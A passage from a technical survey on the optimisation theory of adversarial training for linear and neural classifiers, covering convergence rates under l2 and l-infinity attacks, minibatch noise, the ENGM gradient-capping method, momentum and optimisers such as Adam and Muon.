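Soft-thresholding avoids the overshoot. It is the kind of shrinking that the projection of Ribeiro and colleagues applies to the weights. Here it moves each entry of the first update towards zero by 0.1 (ε times s, where s = 0.5), stopping at zero. The update (0.5, 0.05, …, 0.05) becomes (0.4, 0, …, 0), and the loss falls to 0.546. The table shows both methods over seven updates.

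| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgradient step | 0.693 | 0.744 | 0.416 | 0.715 | 0.373 | 0.240 | 0.201 | 0.258 |
| Soft-thresholding | 0.693 | 0.546 | 0.441 | 0.366 | 0.310 | 0.267 | 0.234 | 0.207 |

Soft-thresholding lowers the loss with every update, but after six updates the subgradient method has the lower loss. This is because each mistake enlarges the next gradient, which makes the first weight grow faster. Even a large step helps here. With η = 10, the subgradient method's loss jumps to 1.313, falls to 0.161, and reaches 0.0006 after three updates.

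The outcome changes if we replace the 100 weak coordinates of 0.1 with 10,000 of 0.01, which leaves the Euclidean length of the input unchanged. With η = 1, the subgradient method then produces losses of 0.693, 9.1, 387 and 46. Each weak weight moves about as far as before, but there are a hundred times as many, and the attacker exploits them all at once. The first soft-thresholded step still gives a loss of 0.546.

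### Rates under an l2 attack

The l2 version avoids this problem because, for a linear model, its only kink is at w = 0. Charles and colleagues use this in their convergence proof. The first update leaves the origin, and every later update has a positive component along the best separating direction, so the weights never return to the origin. The curvature everywhere else along their path stays below a constant, so the analysis for smooth functions applies.

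Suppose the inputs have length at most 1, and let γ be the largest Euclidean margin, meaning the greatest distance that some separating boundary keeps from every training example. Charles and colleagues prove that if ε is below γ, full-batch gradient descent with an exact attack satisfies

robust loss after t steps ≤ 1/t + (1/S) · (1/4 + ln²(t)/(γ − ε)²),

where S is the sum of the step sizes after the first. For a constant step, S grows in proportion to t, so the rate is ln²(t)/t, much better than the 1/√t of the general theory. It is also the rate that earlier work had proved for ordinary training. The theorem caps the step size at 1/(2ε/(γ − ε) + (1 + ε)²), however, which for γ = 1 is 0.235 at ε = 0.5 and 0.046 at ε = 0.9. The closer the attacker comes to making the data inseparable, the smaller the steps that the theorem allows.

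A low robust loss also guarantees a margin. If the average robust loss over n examples is at most ln(2)/n, no example can have a loss above ln 2, so the classifier gets every attacked example right and its margin is at least ε. From this, Charles and colleagues conclude that adversarial training reaches margin ε in a number of steps polynomial in n and 1/(γ − ε), while ordinary gradient descent may need exponentially many.

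Their example of slow ordinary training has a single input (1, 0) with label 1 and starts from weights that point the wrong way, such as (0, 5). The second weight never changes, and the first grows roughly like ln(t). A margin of 0.9 requires the first weight to reach 10.3, which takes about e^10.3, or 30,000, steps. The published theorem gives e^50 or more, which is far too high, but the number of steps does grow exponentially with the size of the wrong initial weight.

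The comparison in the two theorems is somewhat unfair because the polynomial bound assumes a start at zero. From there, ordinary training on this example would reach the maximum margin in one step. Starting both methods at (0, 5) is a better test. With ε = 0.9 and η = 1, adversarial training reaches a margin of 0.9 after seven steps. Under the attack, the large second weight raises the loss, so training shrinks it instead of leaving the first weight to outgrow it.

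Small gradient steps matter here too. Charles and colleagues also consider a procedure that, in each round, fits a new classifier to the original examples and all the adversarial examples found so far. Even if every classifier labels all of these examples correctly, the number of rounds needed to reach a given margin can grow exponentially with the dimension.

In experiments by Li and colleagues on synthetic points and iris flower measurements, adversarial training reduced the ordinary loss faster than ordinary training did. The length of the weights explains much of this. To bring the robust loss down to about 1/t, the weights must reach a length of about ln(t)/(γ − ε). At that length the ordinary loss is about t^(−γ/(γ − ε)), which is 1/t² when ε is half of γ. Li and colleagues move ε closer to γ for longer runs and obtain a bound on the ordinary loss that falls almost like e^(−√T) after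 T steps, compared with 1/T for ordinary training.

### The robust max-margin direction

When the weights grow for ever, their predictions depend only on their direction. For an l-infinity attack, the robust margin of a direction is

min over i of (yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂,

and the robust max-margin direction is the one that makes this as large as possible. For a single example, soft-thresholding the input by ε and rescaling it to length 1 gives this direction. In the example with 100 weak coordinates it is (1, 0, …, 0), with a robust margin of 0.8. Ordinary training from zero on the same example moves along the input itself, which has the largest ordinary margin but a robust margin of −0.14. It would drive the ordinary loss to zero and still fail under attack.

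Li and colleagues proved that adversarial training with the exponential loss, a close relative of the logistic loss, converges to the robust max-margin direction. Their theorem requires very small steps. The cap on the step size η contains a factor e^(−ε√d) for inputs with d coordinates, which is a tolerable 0.18 for a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255. When perturbations are limited in the l_q norm, the cap is also divided by a term that grows like d^(q/2 + 1), which is a more severe restriction. The l_q norm becomes the l-infinity norm as q grows, so Li and colleagues approximate the l-infinity case with a large finite q.

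Their experiment suggests that training doesn't need the tiny steps the proof requires. With two coordinates and q = 1,000, the formula would allow steps of only about 10⁻¹⁴⁸. They used η = 0.1 for 500,000 iterations, and training with q = 1,000 gave similar results to training with the true l-infinity limit.

Feng and Paudice removed the restriction in November 2026. They prove that, for logistic regression on robustly separable data, gradient descent from zero converges to the same direction for every constant η. After t steps, the distance between the normalised weights and the robust max-margin direction is of order ln ln t / ln t. This improves on the 1/√(ln t) rate that follows from Li and colleagues' theorem.

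The proof starts from the same expansion of the squared distance that gives the classical bound, but compares the weights with a point that moves outwards along the robust max-margin direction. In the classical bound, the squared lengths of the updates add up to η²G²T, which produces the floor. Feng and Paudice show that in this proof the sum stays finite however long training runs, because the updates shrink as the probabilities of error fall. The robust loss then falls at a rate of Õ(1/t), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

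The rate for the direction cannot be improved in general, as shown by the inputs (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both with label 1, and ε = 1/4. After the first update both weights stay positive, so the attacker always subtracts 1/4 from each coordinate, leaving (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4). The best direction is (1, 0), and the first weight grows like 4 ln t. The second input also keeps increasing the second weight, by smaller and smaller amounts, so that weight grows like 4 ln ln t. Ignoring smaller terms, the angle to the best direction is about 11 degrees after a million steps and 8 degrees after a billion.

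So the final direction does not depend on η, but training may stop long before reaching it. The Õ(1/t) rate for the loss also omits a constant that depends on η and the data and can be very large.

### What large steps achieve without an attack

In ordinary logistic regression, large steps can speed up convergence considerably. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) analyses separable data with inputs of length at most 1 and ordinary margin γ. With a large step size η, the loss may oscillate at first. This unstable phase lasts at most about 60η/γ² steps if η exceeds the number of examples. Afterwards the loss decreases at every step, at a rate of Õ(1/(ηt)).

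A larger η lengthens the unstable phase but speeds up the stable one. Over T steps, η = γ²T/120 balances these effects and gives a final loss of Õ(1/T²), so doubling T cuts the bound to roughly a quarter. With a constant step, reaching this rate can require the loss to rise early on. Wu and colleagues construct a dataset of two examples on which any constant step that never raises the loss leaves it at c/t or more after t steps, for some positive constant c.

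The stable phase begins once the loss falls below 1/η. With this kind of loss, an example whose correct label has probability p adds curvature of at most p(1 − p), which is never more than its loss, −ln p. So when the average loss is below 1/η, the curvature is also below 1/η, which is half the stability threshold of 2/η.

Two further results give tighter bounds on the length of the unstable phase. Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, show that for two-dimensional data its length does not grow with η, provided η is large enough. Gradient descent with a large enough η therefore reaches any target loss in a number of steps that depends only on the data. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, extend the analysis to any dimension. With η set to 1 divided by the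 target loss, gradient descent needs at most a constant times lnᵖ(1/target) steps, where p depends on the margin and on the rank of the data (the number of independent directions among the inputs).

The exponent p can be very large. For γ = 0.1, Gong and Li's formula gives p = 0 at rank 2, 37 at rank 10, and 228 at rank 114 or more. For a target loss of one in a million, ln(1/target) is 13.8, and 13.8³⁷ is about 10⁴². Wu and colleagues' older bound is far smaller at such targets, so in higher dimensions the new result is useful mainly for extremely small losses. Gong and Li prove no lower bound, and the true number of steps may be much smaller than either upper bound.

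### A dataset for every budget

Under an l-infinity attack, neither the stable phase nor the speed-up is guaranteed. Feng and Paudice prove that for every ε between 0 and 2 and every budget T above 64/ε, there is a robustly separable dataset on which

- the robust loss after T steps exceeds a positive constant that depends only on ε, whatever constant η the trainer chooses;
- the loss rises infinitely often if training continues for ever.

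The dataset contains one example with label 1. Its first coordinate is 2 and its other 16T⁴ coordinates each equal 1/(4T²), so its Euclidean length is √5 for every T. The robust max-margin direction uses only the first coordinate. This construction is an extreme version of the earlier example with many weak coordinates.

If η is small, the loss cannot fall far, because the score under attack is at most 4ηT after T steps. If η is large, the weak weights oscillate for all T steps: they start slightly positive, jump to about −εη, return to just above zero, and repeat. The strong coordinate still adds at most 4ηT to the score, but the weak coordinates together subtract at least εηT²/2. For ε = 1 and T = 65, these amounts are 260η and about 2,110η, so the score under attack is negative. The proof shows that these two cases cover every constant step size.

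The proof gives a small constant, ln(1 + ε/192), which is about 0.005 for ε = 1, so the theorem still allows the loss to fall substantially from its starting value of 0.693 at the shortest budgets. For longer budgets, the same argument gives a stronger bound than the theorem states. At T = 10,000 and ε = 1, it shows that the loss stays above 0.66, so training has barely reduced it.

The loss also keeps rising again and again for a related reason. Late in training, s barely changes from one step to the next. When the weak weights go from positive to negative and back, the upward step is slightly longer than the downward one because the attacker leaves a slightly larger input on the upward step. The weak weights therefore end each pair of steps slightly higher. Across so many coordinates, this increases the loss by more than the change in the strong weight reduces it over the two steps, so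 at least one of those steps must have raised the loss.

The same argument applies to the small example with 100 weak coordinates. The weak weights take about three steps down for each step up, and each cycle contains at least one rise in the loss. These rises shrink as s does, and the loss still tends to zero. Wu and colleagues' argument for a stable phase fails here because a kink has no finite curvature, so overshooting remains possible however low the loss gets.

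### Why both theorems are true

Feng and Paudice's two results are compatible because they fix the dataset and the number of iterations in different orders. The positive theorem guarantees a loss of Õ(1/t) for any constant step size on a fixed dataset as t grows, so the hidden constant may depend on the number of coordinates. In the negative theorem, the number of iterations T is fixed first, and the loss is still above a constant after T iterations on a dataset that depends on T. On the dataset built for T = 65, the loss does eventually go to zero. A larger T requires a new dataset with more coordinates, on which the Õ(1/t) guarantee takes longer to become useful.

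The classical bound depends on dimension in the same way. An l-infinity attack can add up to ε√d to the length of a subgradient, so G can be that large. The guarantee DG/√T is then of little use until T exceeds roughly ε²d. With T = 65 and ε = 1, the construction has about 286 million coordinates, so ε²d is also about 286 million. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, ε√d is only 1.74.

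Real images have far fewer coordinates than the theorem requires. With 3,072 coordinates, the construction fits only up to T = 3, but the proof needs a budget of more than 32 steps even at the largest allowed ε. The theorem rules out a convergence rate that holds for all dimensions, but it does not show that large steps fail on any standard dataset. It also concerns linear models, whose kinks are in different places from those of neural networks.

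The negative theorem also depends on the constant step size, because a single reduction is enough to defeat its construction. On the earlier example with 10,000 weak coordinates, a first step of η = 10 leaves every weak weight at 0.05. A second step of η = 0.263 returns them all to zero without undoing the first weight's progress, and the loss is then 0.015. The same two-step schedule, with different numbers, works on the dataset in the proof. Real data would be harder to handle this way, because different weak weights would need reductions of different sizes. The bounds for general decaying schedules also contain G, so they don't prove success within T steps either. However, standard recipes lower the learning rate late in training, so the negative theorem does not cover them.

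The last assumption is the convention sign(0) = 0. It gives the shortest subgradient of ‖w‖₁, but not of the robust loss as a whole. In the construction, the shortest subgradient of the whole loss leaves every weak weight at zero, because the attacker can cancel the weak inputs completely. Starting from zero with ε = 1 and η = 20, one step with this subgradient gives a score of 10 under attack and a loss of about 0.00005.

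A different rule at zero would not help much from a random start, because hardly any weight is exactly zero and the weak weights would still overshoot when they came close. Feng and Paudice also point out that the loss repeatedly rises between points where it has an ordinary gradient. Soft-thresholding deals with both situations because it stops a weight at zero instead of letting it cross. A method that treats the l1 term separately can easily minimise the loss in these examples, so the failure comes from using plain gradient steps of constant size.

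## Minibatch noise and momentum

The convergence rates for full-batch training apply when every update uses every training example. With ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10, one such update would take 500,000 attack steps. Minibatches require fewer attack steps per update but make the updates noisy.

### What sampling adds to a kink

Let gᵢ be the weight gradient of example i at its worst perturbation, and g the average of the gᵢ over the training set. The gradient variance σ² is the average of ‖gᵢ − g‖². A minibatch of B random examples estimates g with an expected squared error of σ²/B. In the subgradient bound for convex losses, this error adds to G²:

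expected average gap ≤ D²/(2ηT) + η(G² + σ²/B)/2.

Full-batch gradient descent with a small constant step converges when the loss is smooth, so any floor comes only from minibatch noise, and larger minibatches lower it. If the loss has kinks, the G² part of the bound remains even when the minibatch is the whole dataset.

Sampling can also hide a kink in the loss. Take a linear classifier with ε = 0.2 and a coordinate for which yx is 0.3 in 60% of the examples and −0.3 in the rest, and suppose all the examples are equally hard for the model. The average of yx is 0.06, which is less than ε, so the best weight for this coordinate is zero. But in a minibatch of one, the average is always 0.3 or −0.3, which exceeds ε in magnitude, so the coordinate seems useful. The same happens in about 16% of minibatches of four, but almost never in minibatches of 128. Soft-thresholding does not help, because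 a non-zero weight really is better for that particular minibatch.

Averaging the weights over many updates cancels much of the oscillation. For example, gradient descent on |w| with η = 0.1 ended up alternating between 0.05 and −0.05, which average to zero. For a convex loss, the loss at the average is never higher than the average loss, so the bound above also holds for the averaged weights. However, the early weights can pull the average away from the minimum. In this run, the average is 0.05 over the first 100 points and zero over the last 50. Reducing η instead shrinks both the overshoot and the noise in each update. This doesn't depend on convexity, whereas averaging can fail for a neural network because the average of two good settings of its weights can be bad.

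### A stochastic rate for l2 attacks

For linear classifiers under an l2 attack, Charles and colleagues prove that single-example updates achieve nearly the full-batch rate. They assume, as in their full-batch theorem, that the attack is exact and ε is below the largest margin γ. With probability at least 1 − p, the average of the weights over t updates has a robust loss of Õ(ln(1/p)/t). The averaged weights reach a margin of ε after a number of updates polynomial in 1/(γ − ε) and ln(1/p).

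The rate is faster than the general 1/√t because the gradient noise shrinks as the robust loss falls. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, an example's gradient has length at most s(1 + ε), where s is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label under attack. Since s is at most 1 and never exceeds the example's loss under attack, s² doesn't exceed that loss either, so the average squared gradient length is at most (1 + ε)² times the robust loss.

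We can put this into the expansion of the squared distance and compare the weights with the max-margin classifier scaled to length ln(T)/(γ − ε), whose robust loss is at most 1/T. Starting from zero with η = 1/(1 + ε)², the result is

expected average robust loss ≤ (1 + ε)² ln²(T) / ((γ − ε)² T) + 2/T.

The same calculation works for l-infinity attacks if we replace 1 + ε with 1 + ε√d and γ − ε with the largest robust margin. The bound then depends on the number of coordinates d. It must depend on d because Feng and Paudice construct datasets on which any constant step size fails.

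If the attacker can make the data inseparable, the noise does not fade, and the same probably holds for neural networks at large ε.

### Gradient variance in neural networks

Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, compared the gradients of single examples in ordinary training and in ten-step PGD training at ε = 8/255. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a smaller network on SVHN for 100 passes through the data. The gradients' average length and variance were both higher in adversarial training. When the learning rate η dropped from 0.1 to 0.01 after 75 passes, both quantities fell sharply in ordinary training but rose in adversarial training.

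They also varied ε and averaged the measurements over the whole of training.

| ε × 255 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient length | 4.25 | 5.10 | 6.09 | 7.73 | 10.04 | 14.21 |
| Gradient variance σ² | 118.1 | 118.7 | 121.8 | 141.7 | 185.2 | 253.5 |

The variance hardly changes up to ε = 4/255 and then more than doubles. The average length grows faster, so the variance falls from about 6.5 times the squared average length at ε = 0 to 1.8 times at 8/255. In ordinary training, most of the variance probably comes from a few examples that the network still misclassifies, while under attack a much larger share of the examples have substantial gradients.

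Dabouei and colleagues argue that the higher variance slows SGD with momentum because each update then suits only some of the minibatch's examples. They cite an earlier analysis of smooth non-convex losses in which the error grows in proportion to σ². Under such a bound, once noise dominates, the number of updates needed to reach a given gradient length is also proportional to σ². If nothing else changed, an increase from 118.1 to 185.2 would therefore require 57% more updates. But the attack also changes the smoothness of the loss and the size of the full gradient, and the table gives neither.

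The rise in σ² after the learning rate drops does not necessarily make the updates noisier. The optimiser multiplies each gradient by η, so after a tenfold cut in η, σ² would have to rise more than a hundredfold for their noise to increase. The rise is consistent with the large gradients that Liu and colleagues measured late in adversarial training.

### ENGM: a cap on each example

Dabouei and colleagues propose example-normalised gradient descent with momentum (ENGM), which limits how much any one example can contribute to an update. One update works as follows, where κ is the largest gradient length allowed.

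1. Attack every example in the minibatch as usual.
2. Compute each example's weight gradient gᵢ separately.
3. Set aᵢ = min(κ/‖gᵢ‖, 1).
4. Update m ← βm + (1/B) Σᵢ aᵢgᵢ, then θ ← θ − ηm.

Suppose four gradients have lengths 2, 3, 4 and 40, and κ = 5. ENGM shortens only the last one, to length 5, so its share of the total length falls from 82% to 36%. Ordinary gradient clipping would leave the shares unchanged because it shortens the minibatch average.

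Dabouei and colleagues prove that the cap keeps the variance below 4κ². The bound can be tightened to κ², because vectors no longer than κ cannot have a larger variance, so the κ = 5 used for ResNet-18 guarantees a variance of at most 25. A second theorem gives ENGM a convergence rate of O(κ), independent of σ², provided that the average loss is smooth, which the robust loss often is not. Despite this rate, a smaller cap does not always speed up training, since a tiny κ barely moves the weights, and Dabouei and colleagues found that small values lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

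The cap also changes where training ends. Suppose nine examples have the loss ½w² and a tenth has ½(w − 10)². The average loss is lowest at w = 1, where the nine gradients of 1 balance one of −9. With a cap of κ = 5, the last gradient is cut to −5, and the gradients balance at w ≈ 0.56 instead. The average loss there is about 0.10 above its minimum, and further training cannot remove this gap. In return, ENGM is less influenced by its hardest examples.

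Separate gradients are expensive, since the network needs a backward pass for every example. Dabouei and colleagues found that the length of an example's weight gradient is roughly a linear function of the length of its input gradient, and one backward pass gives the input gradients of the whole minibatch. A linear classifier shows why this is plausible, because the two lengths are s‖x + δ‖ and s‖w‖, with the same factor s. The faster variant A-ENGM refits the linear relation every 50 updates, and N-ENGM simply assumes that the two lengths are proportional. Both multiply each example's loss by the estimated aᵢ and then run SGD with momentum. (The published algorithm has "max" instead of "min" in the formula for the estimate, which would lengthen small gradients and leave large ones alone.)

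The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs. The PGD columns give accuracy at the best and last checkpoints.

| Update | Clean | PGD, best | PGD, last | AutoAttack | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 84.70 | 50.87 | 44.15 | 46.77 | 0.60 |
| The same, minibatch gradient clipped | 83.98 | 51.88 | 46.62 | 47.59 | 0.61 |
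| Minibatch gradient scaled to length 1 | 83.73 | 51.95 | 46.80 | 47.75 | 0.63 |
| Every example scaled to one length | 82.91 | 50.05 | 44.04 | 46.54 | 5.05 |
| N-ENGM | 84.36 | 52.19 | 48.79 | 48.06 | 0.75 |
| A-ENGM | 83.61 | 52.46 | 49.75 | 48.46 | 0.83 |
| ENGM | 83.44 | 53.04 | 52.76 | 49.24 | 5.06 |

Plain clipping gives a third of ENGM's gain under AutoAttack with almost no extra computation. Scaling every example's gradient to the same length is slightly worse than SGD, so shortening long gradients helps but lengthening short ones does not. ENGM's PGD figures for the best and last checkpoints show a drop of 0.5%, but the paper reports a drop of 3.9%, so at least one of the numbers is wrong.

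Across three datasets and four adversarial training methods, ENGM raised AutoAttack accuracy by an average of about two percentage points for l-infinity perturbations and 1.16 for l2. On a much larger network trained with AWP, which also perturbs the weights during training, it raised accuracy from 56.17% to 57.45%. On unperturbed images, SGD with momentum was slightly more accurate than ENGM. These are all test accuracies, and Dabouei and colleagues do not report how far each method reduced the robust training loss, so the gains could come from faster optimisation or from less overfitting.

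Using a larger minibatch would test the variance explanation more directly. Based on the measurements above, raising the batch size from 128 to about 200 at ε = 8/255 would return σ²/B to its level in ordinary training, with 57% more attack computation per update. If variance alone held SGD back, the larger batch should recover some of ENGM's gain without biasing the gradient. Dabouei and colleagues keep the batch size at 128 and β at 0.9, so their experiments do not isolate the effect of either.

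### An exact learning curve for l2 attacks

*Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) calculates the effect of noise exactly instead of bounding it. The analysis covers linear and some closely related models, with data from one or two Gaussian distributions and an exact ℓ₂ attack. Each update uses one new example. As the number of coordinates d grows, random fluctuations in quantities such as the robust loss average out, and the learning curves of these quantities approach the solution of a system of d coupled differential equations.

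The simplest case is linear regression with inputs of covariance K and labels y = w*·x, without label noise. Let R be half the average squared residual. The residuals are Gaussian, so their average absolute value is √(2/π) · √(2R), and the robust loss is

R_adv = R + ε√(2/π) ‖w‖₂ √(2R) + ε²‖w‖₂²/2.

With a step size of η/d and time t equal to the number of updates divided by d, SGD behaves like the random process

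dw = −η ∇R_adv dt + η √(2R_adv K/d) dB,

where B is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The first term is the average update and the second is the sampling noise, which grows with the robust loss.

Sabelli rewrites the average update as a step on the ordinary loss with an l2 penalty, −η_eff(∇R + λ_eff w). With q = ‖w‖₂/√(2R),

- η_eff = η(1 + ε√(2/π) q);
- λ_eff = (ε² + ε√(2/π)/q) / (1 + ε√(2/π) q).

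The effective learning rate η_eff and the penalty λ_eff both change during training. At ε = 0.5 and q = 0.1, when the weights are small and the errors large, η_eff is 1.04η and the penalty is strong, at λ_eff ≈ 4.1. At q = 10, when the model fits well, η_eff is about 5η and λ_eff is only 0.06. The attack therefore increases the effective learning rate when a smaller one would help the weights settle.

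In ordinary noiseless regression, any constant learning rate η below 2d/Tr(K), where Tr(K) is the sum of the diagonal entries of K, moves the weights closer to w*. The sampling noise vanishes at w* because every residual there is zero. Under attack, every example has a loss even at the best robust weights, and sampling noise pushes the weights away again. The largest η that moves the weights closer to this optimum shrinks to zero as they approach it, so no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress.

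A constant η also biases the result. When K is the identity matrix, w* minimises the robust loss if ε is at most √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and zero weights minimise it if ε is at least √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. For ε between these values, the best weights are a scaled-down w*, with a scale of one half at ε = 1. For ε = 0.5 and a w* of length 1, the lowest robust loss is 0.125, and Sabelli's equations for the long-run limit give the following.

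| η | Average weights, as a share of w* | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.204 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.131 |

Noise keeps the residuals above zero, which keeps λ_eff above zero and shrinks the weights. Averaging the weights would remove the fluctuations but not the shrinkage, whereas lowering η reduces both. These limits assume that q settles to a constant. Sabelli gives numerical evidence for this but no proof.

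Sabelli also derives two ideal learning-rate schedules. At each update, one brings the weights as close as possible to the best ones, and the other lowers the robust loss as much as possible. They perform similarly when all directions in the data have similar variance. When the variances differ widely, the second can take much smaller steps, because the steep directions limit the step size while most of the remaining error lies in the flat ones. A large λ_eff reduces the difference. Neither schedule is usable as it stands, since both require knowing the solution in advance.

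The formulas do not carry over to l-infinity attacks. Sabelli's equations track quadratic quantities such as ‖w‖₂² and the average squared residual, which determine the robust loss under an l2 attack. An l-infinity attack replaces ‖w‖₂ with ‖w‖₁, which those quantities do not determine. Two weight vectors of the same Euclidean length can differ in l1 norm by a factor of √d. The theory also requires the robust loss to have a gradient along the path, and under l-infinity attacks the kinks at zero weights can prevent this. The argument about noise at the best weights is more general, since individual examples whose loss stays positive there usually have gradients that cancel only on average.

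### Momentum and the effective step size

SGD with momentum is also known as the heavy-ball method. With g(θ) for the gradient at the attacked inputs, its update can be written without the running direction m:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η g(θ_t) + β(θ_t − θ_{t−1}).

Nesterov's version first moves ahead in the previous direction and computes the gradient there:

φ_t = θ_t + β(θ_t − θ_{t−1}), θ_{t+1} = φ_t − η g(φ_t).

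Adversarial training with Nesterov momentum should compute its perturbations against the network with weights φ_t, because the worst perturbation for θ_t may not be the worst for φ_t.

Each gradient affects all later heavy-ball updates, first with weight η, then ηβ, ηβ², and so on. These weights sum to η/(1 − β), the effective step size. Raising β from 0 to 0.9 at the same η also multiplies the effective step size by ten (from 0.1 to 1 when η = 0.1), so a fair test of momentum should adjust η to keep η/(1 − β) constant. With this adjustment, SGD has nearly the same noise floor with and without momentum when the loss is smooth and the steps are small.

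Near a kink, momentum first makes the overshoot worse and can then reduce it. For |w|, starting from 0.95 with η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the effective step is 0.1. Momentum carries w to zero in 17 steps and then on to −0.18, further than plain steps of 0.1 would go. But the gradient changes sign as w crosses zero, so successive gradients partly cancel. After 43 steps, w stays within 0.02 of zero. Plain steps of 0.1 never get closer than 0.05, and plain steps of 0.01 take about 95 updates to reach zero.

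### Why acceleration needs smoothness

This example has only one weight, and the advantage it shows does not extend to convex losses with kinks in general. For smooth convex losses, Nesterov's method, with a β that rises towards 1, guarantees a gap of at most 2LD²/(T + 1)² after T steps, compared with LD²/(2T) for gradient descent with η = 1/L. Guaranteeing a gap of at most LD²/10,000 therefore takes 141 steps with Nesterov's method and 5,000 with gradient descent. Nesterov's proof relies on the gradient at φ_t predicting the loss nearby, which smoothness ensures. At a kink, the gradient may reflect only one of several perturbations that are about equally bad.

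Suppose an attacker has d options, the loss under option j is the weight w_j, and all weights start at zero. The robust loss is then the largest weight. Each subgradient can involve just one weight, in which case at least one weight is still zero after T < d updates, and the robust loss is at least zero. The best weight vector of length 1 has every entry equal to −1/√d, which gives a robust loss of −1/√d. With d = T + 1, the gap is therefore at least 1/√(T + 1). Momentum cannot help, because it only recombines gradients already computed.

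A smooth reformulation avoids this limit because it uses more information per step than a single subgradient. In the method of Ribeiro and colleagues for logistic regression, the projection handles every kink of the l1 norm at once, so Nesterov's extrapolation achieves its usual rate of 1/T². Minibatch noise adds a term of order σD/√(BT) to the bound, and no choice of momentum improves that term's dependence on T. Acceleration therefore matters most when batches are large or early in training.

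### Faster rates for the robust margin

When the data stay separable under attack, momentum can also speed up the approach to the largest robust margin. In *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023, not the group that introduced FOSC) study linear classifiers with the exponential loss, exact attacks and full-batch updates. They limit the perturbation in the l_s norm, where s = 2 gives the Euclidean norm. For n examples, they bound the difference between the largest robust margin and the margin reached after T updates.

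| Limit on the perturbation | Gradient descent | Nesterov-style method |
|---|---|---|
| l_s with 1 < s ≤ 2 | ln(n)/T | ln(n)/T² |
| l_s with 2 < s < ∞ | no new rate | (ln(n) + d^(1 − 2/s) ε⁴)/T |
| l-infinity | not covered | not covered |

The table omits constants and, in the first row, terms that depend on ε and the dimension. The earlier rate from Li and colleagues was only 1/ln(T). Ignoring constants, getting the margin within 0.01 of the best would take about e¹⁰⁰ updates at a rate of 1/ln(T), 100 at 1/T and 10 at 1/T².

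Most of this improvement comes from the step size. Wang and colleagues divide the gradient by the current robust loss R, which stops the updates from shrinking as the loss falls. Their Nesterov-style method also keeps a running total z, starts with w and z at zero, and repeats

φ_t = w_{t−1} + 2z_{t−1}/(t − 1),

z_t = z_{t−1} − (t/2) ∇R(φ_t)/R(φ_t),

w_t = w_{t−1} + 2z_t/(t + 1).

At the first step, φ₁ is zero. The total z never discards old gradients, unlike heavy-ball momentum with a fixed β. The printed algorithm computes the attack at w_t before w_t exists, so the intended point is presumably φ_t.

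Both theorems also limit ε relative to the largest perturbation radius at which the ordinary max-margin classifier still classifies every example correctly. The gradient descent result requires ε to be less than half of that radius, and the accelerated result requires it to be at most a third.

For CIFAR-10 inputs, the l_s ball with s = 1,000 and a radius of 1.008ε contains the l-infinity ball of radius ε, so the l-infinity case, which the theorem omits, is very close to one it covers. However, as a weight passes through zero, the worst perturbation jumps at s = ∞, whereas for finite s it changes continuously, although very quickly when s is large. The 1/T rate could carry over to l-infinity attacks, but only if its hidden constant stays bounded as s grows. Such a result would not contradict the negative theorem of Feng and Paudice, which concerns constant step sizes, because dividing by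 the loss makes the steps grow during training.

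## Adam, Muon and other optimisers compared with SGD

Momentum combines past gradients, but it treats every weight alike. Adam, Muon and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) also change the direction of the step. This can change how fast the robust loss falls and which weights training ends at. An optimiser may therefore fit the attacked training examples faster without producing a more robust network.

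### What each optimiser does to the gradient

For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,

θ ← θ − ηm/√v.

Adam adds a tiny constant to the denominator of its update to prevent division by zero, and its usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. If one weight has a steady gradient of 10 and another has 0.1, SGD moves the first a hundred times as far, while Adam moves both by about the learning rate η. AdamW differs from Adam only in how it applies weight decay. It multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each update, whereas Adam adds the decay to the gradient and then rescales both.

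Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix W and accumulates gradients in a matrix M, as SGD with momentum does. A singular value decomposition, M = USVᵀ, splits M into separate directions, and the diagonal of S gives the strength of each. Muon sets all the strengths to 1:

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηUVᵀ.

If the singular values of M are 3 and 1, SGD moves three times as far in the first direction as in the second, while Muon moves equally far in both. The matrix UVᵀ is semi-orthogonal, meaning that its rows or columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes it as the semi-orthogonal matrix closest to M.

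Computing an exact decomposition at every update would be slow, so the version of Muon that Yan and colleagues describe starts from X = M/‖M‖, where ‖M‖ is the root of the sum of squared entries, and repeats X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX a few times. Each repetition turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.8 reaches 0.995 after two repetitions, but a value of 0.03 reaches only 0.22 after five, so the weakest directions still contribute less to the update than the others.

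SAM first moves the weights θ a small distance ρ along the loss gradient g, to θ + ρg/‖g‖. It then computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights, so each update needs two gradients. This steers training away from places where the loss rises steeply nearby.

### Steepest descent in different norms

Steepest descent chooses the weight change of norm at most 1 that lowers the loss most to first order. The calculation is the same as for the attacker's best small step, and the answer again depends on which norm is used.

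| Norm that limits the weight change | Best step | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| l2 | against the gradient | gradient descent |
| l-infinity | −sign(g) | sign descent, a relative of Adam |
| l1 | only the weight with the steepest slope | coordinate descent |
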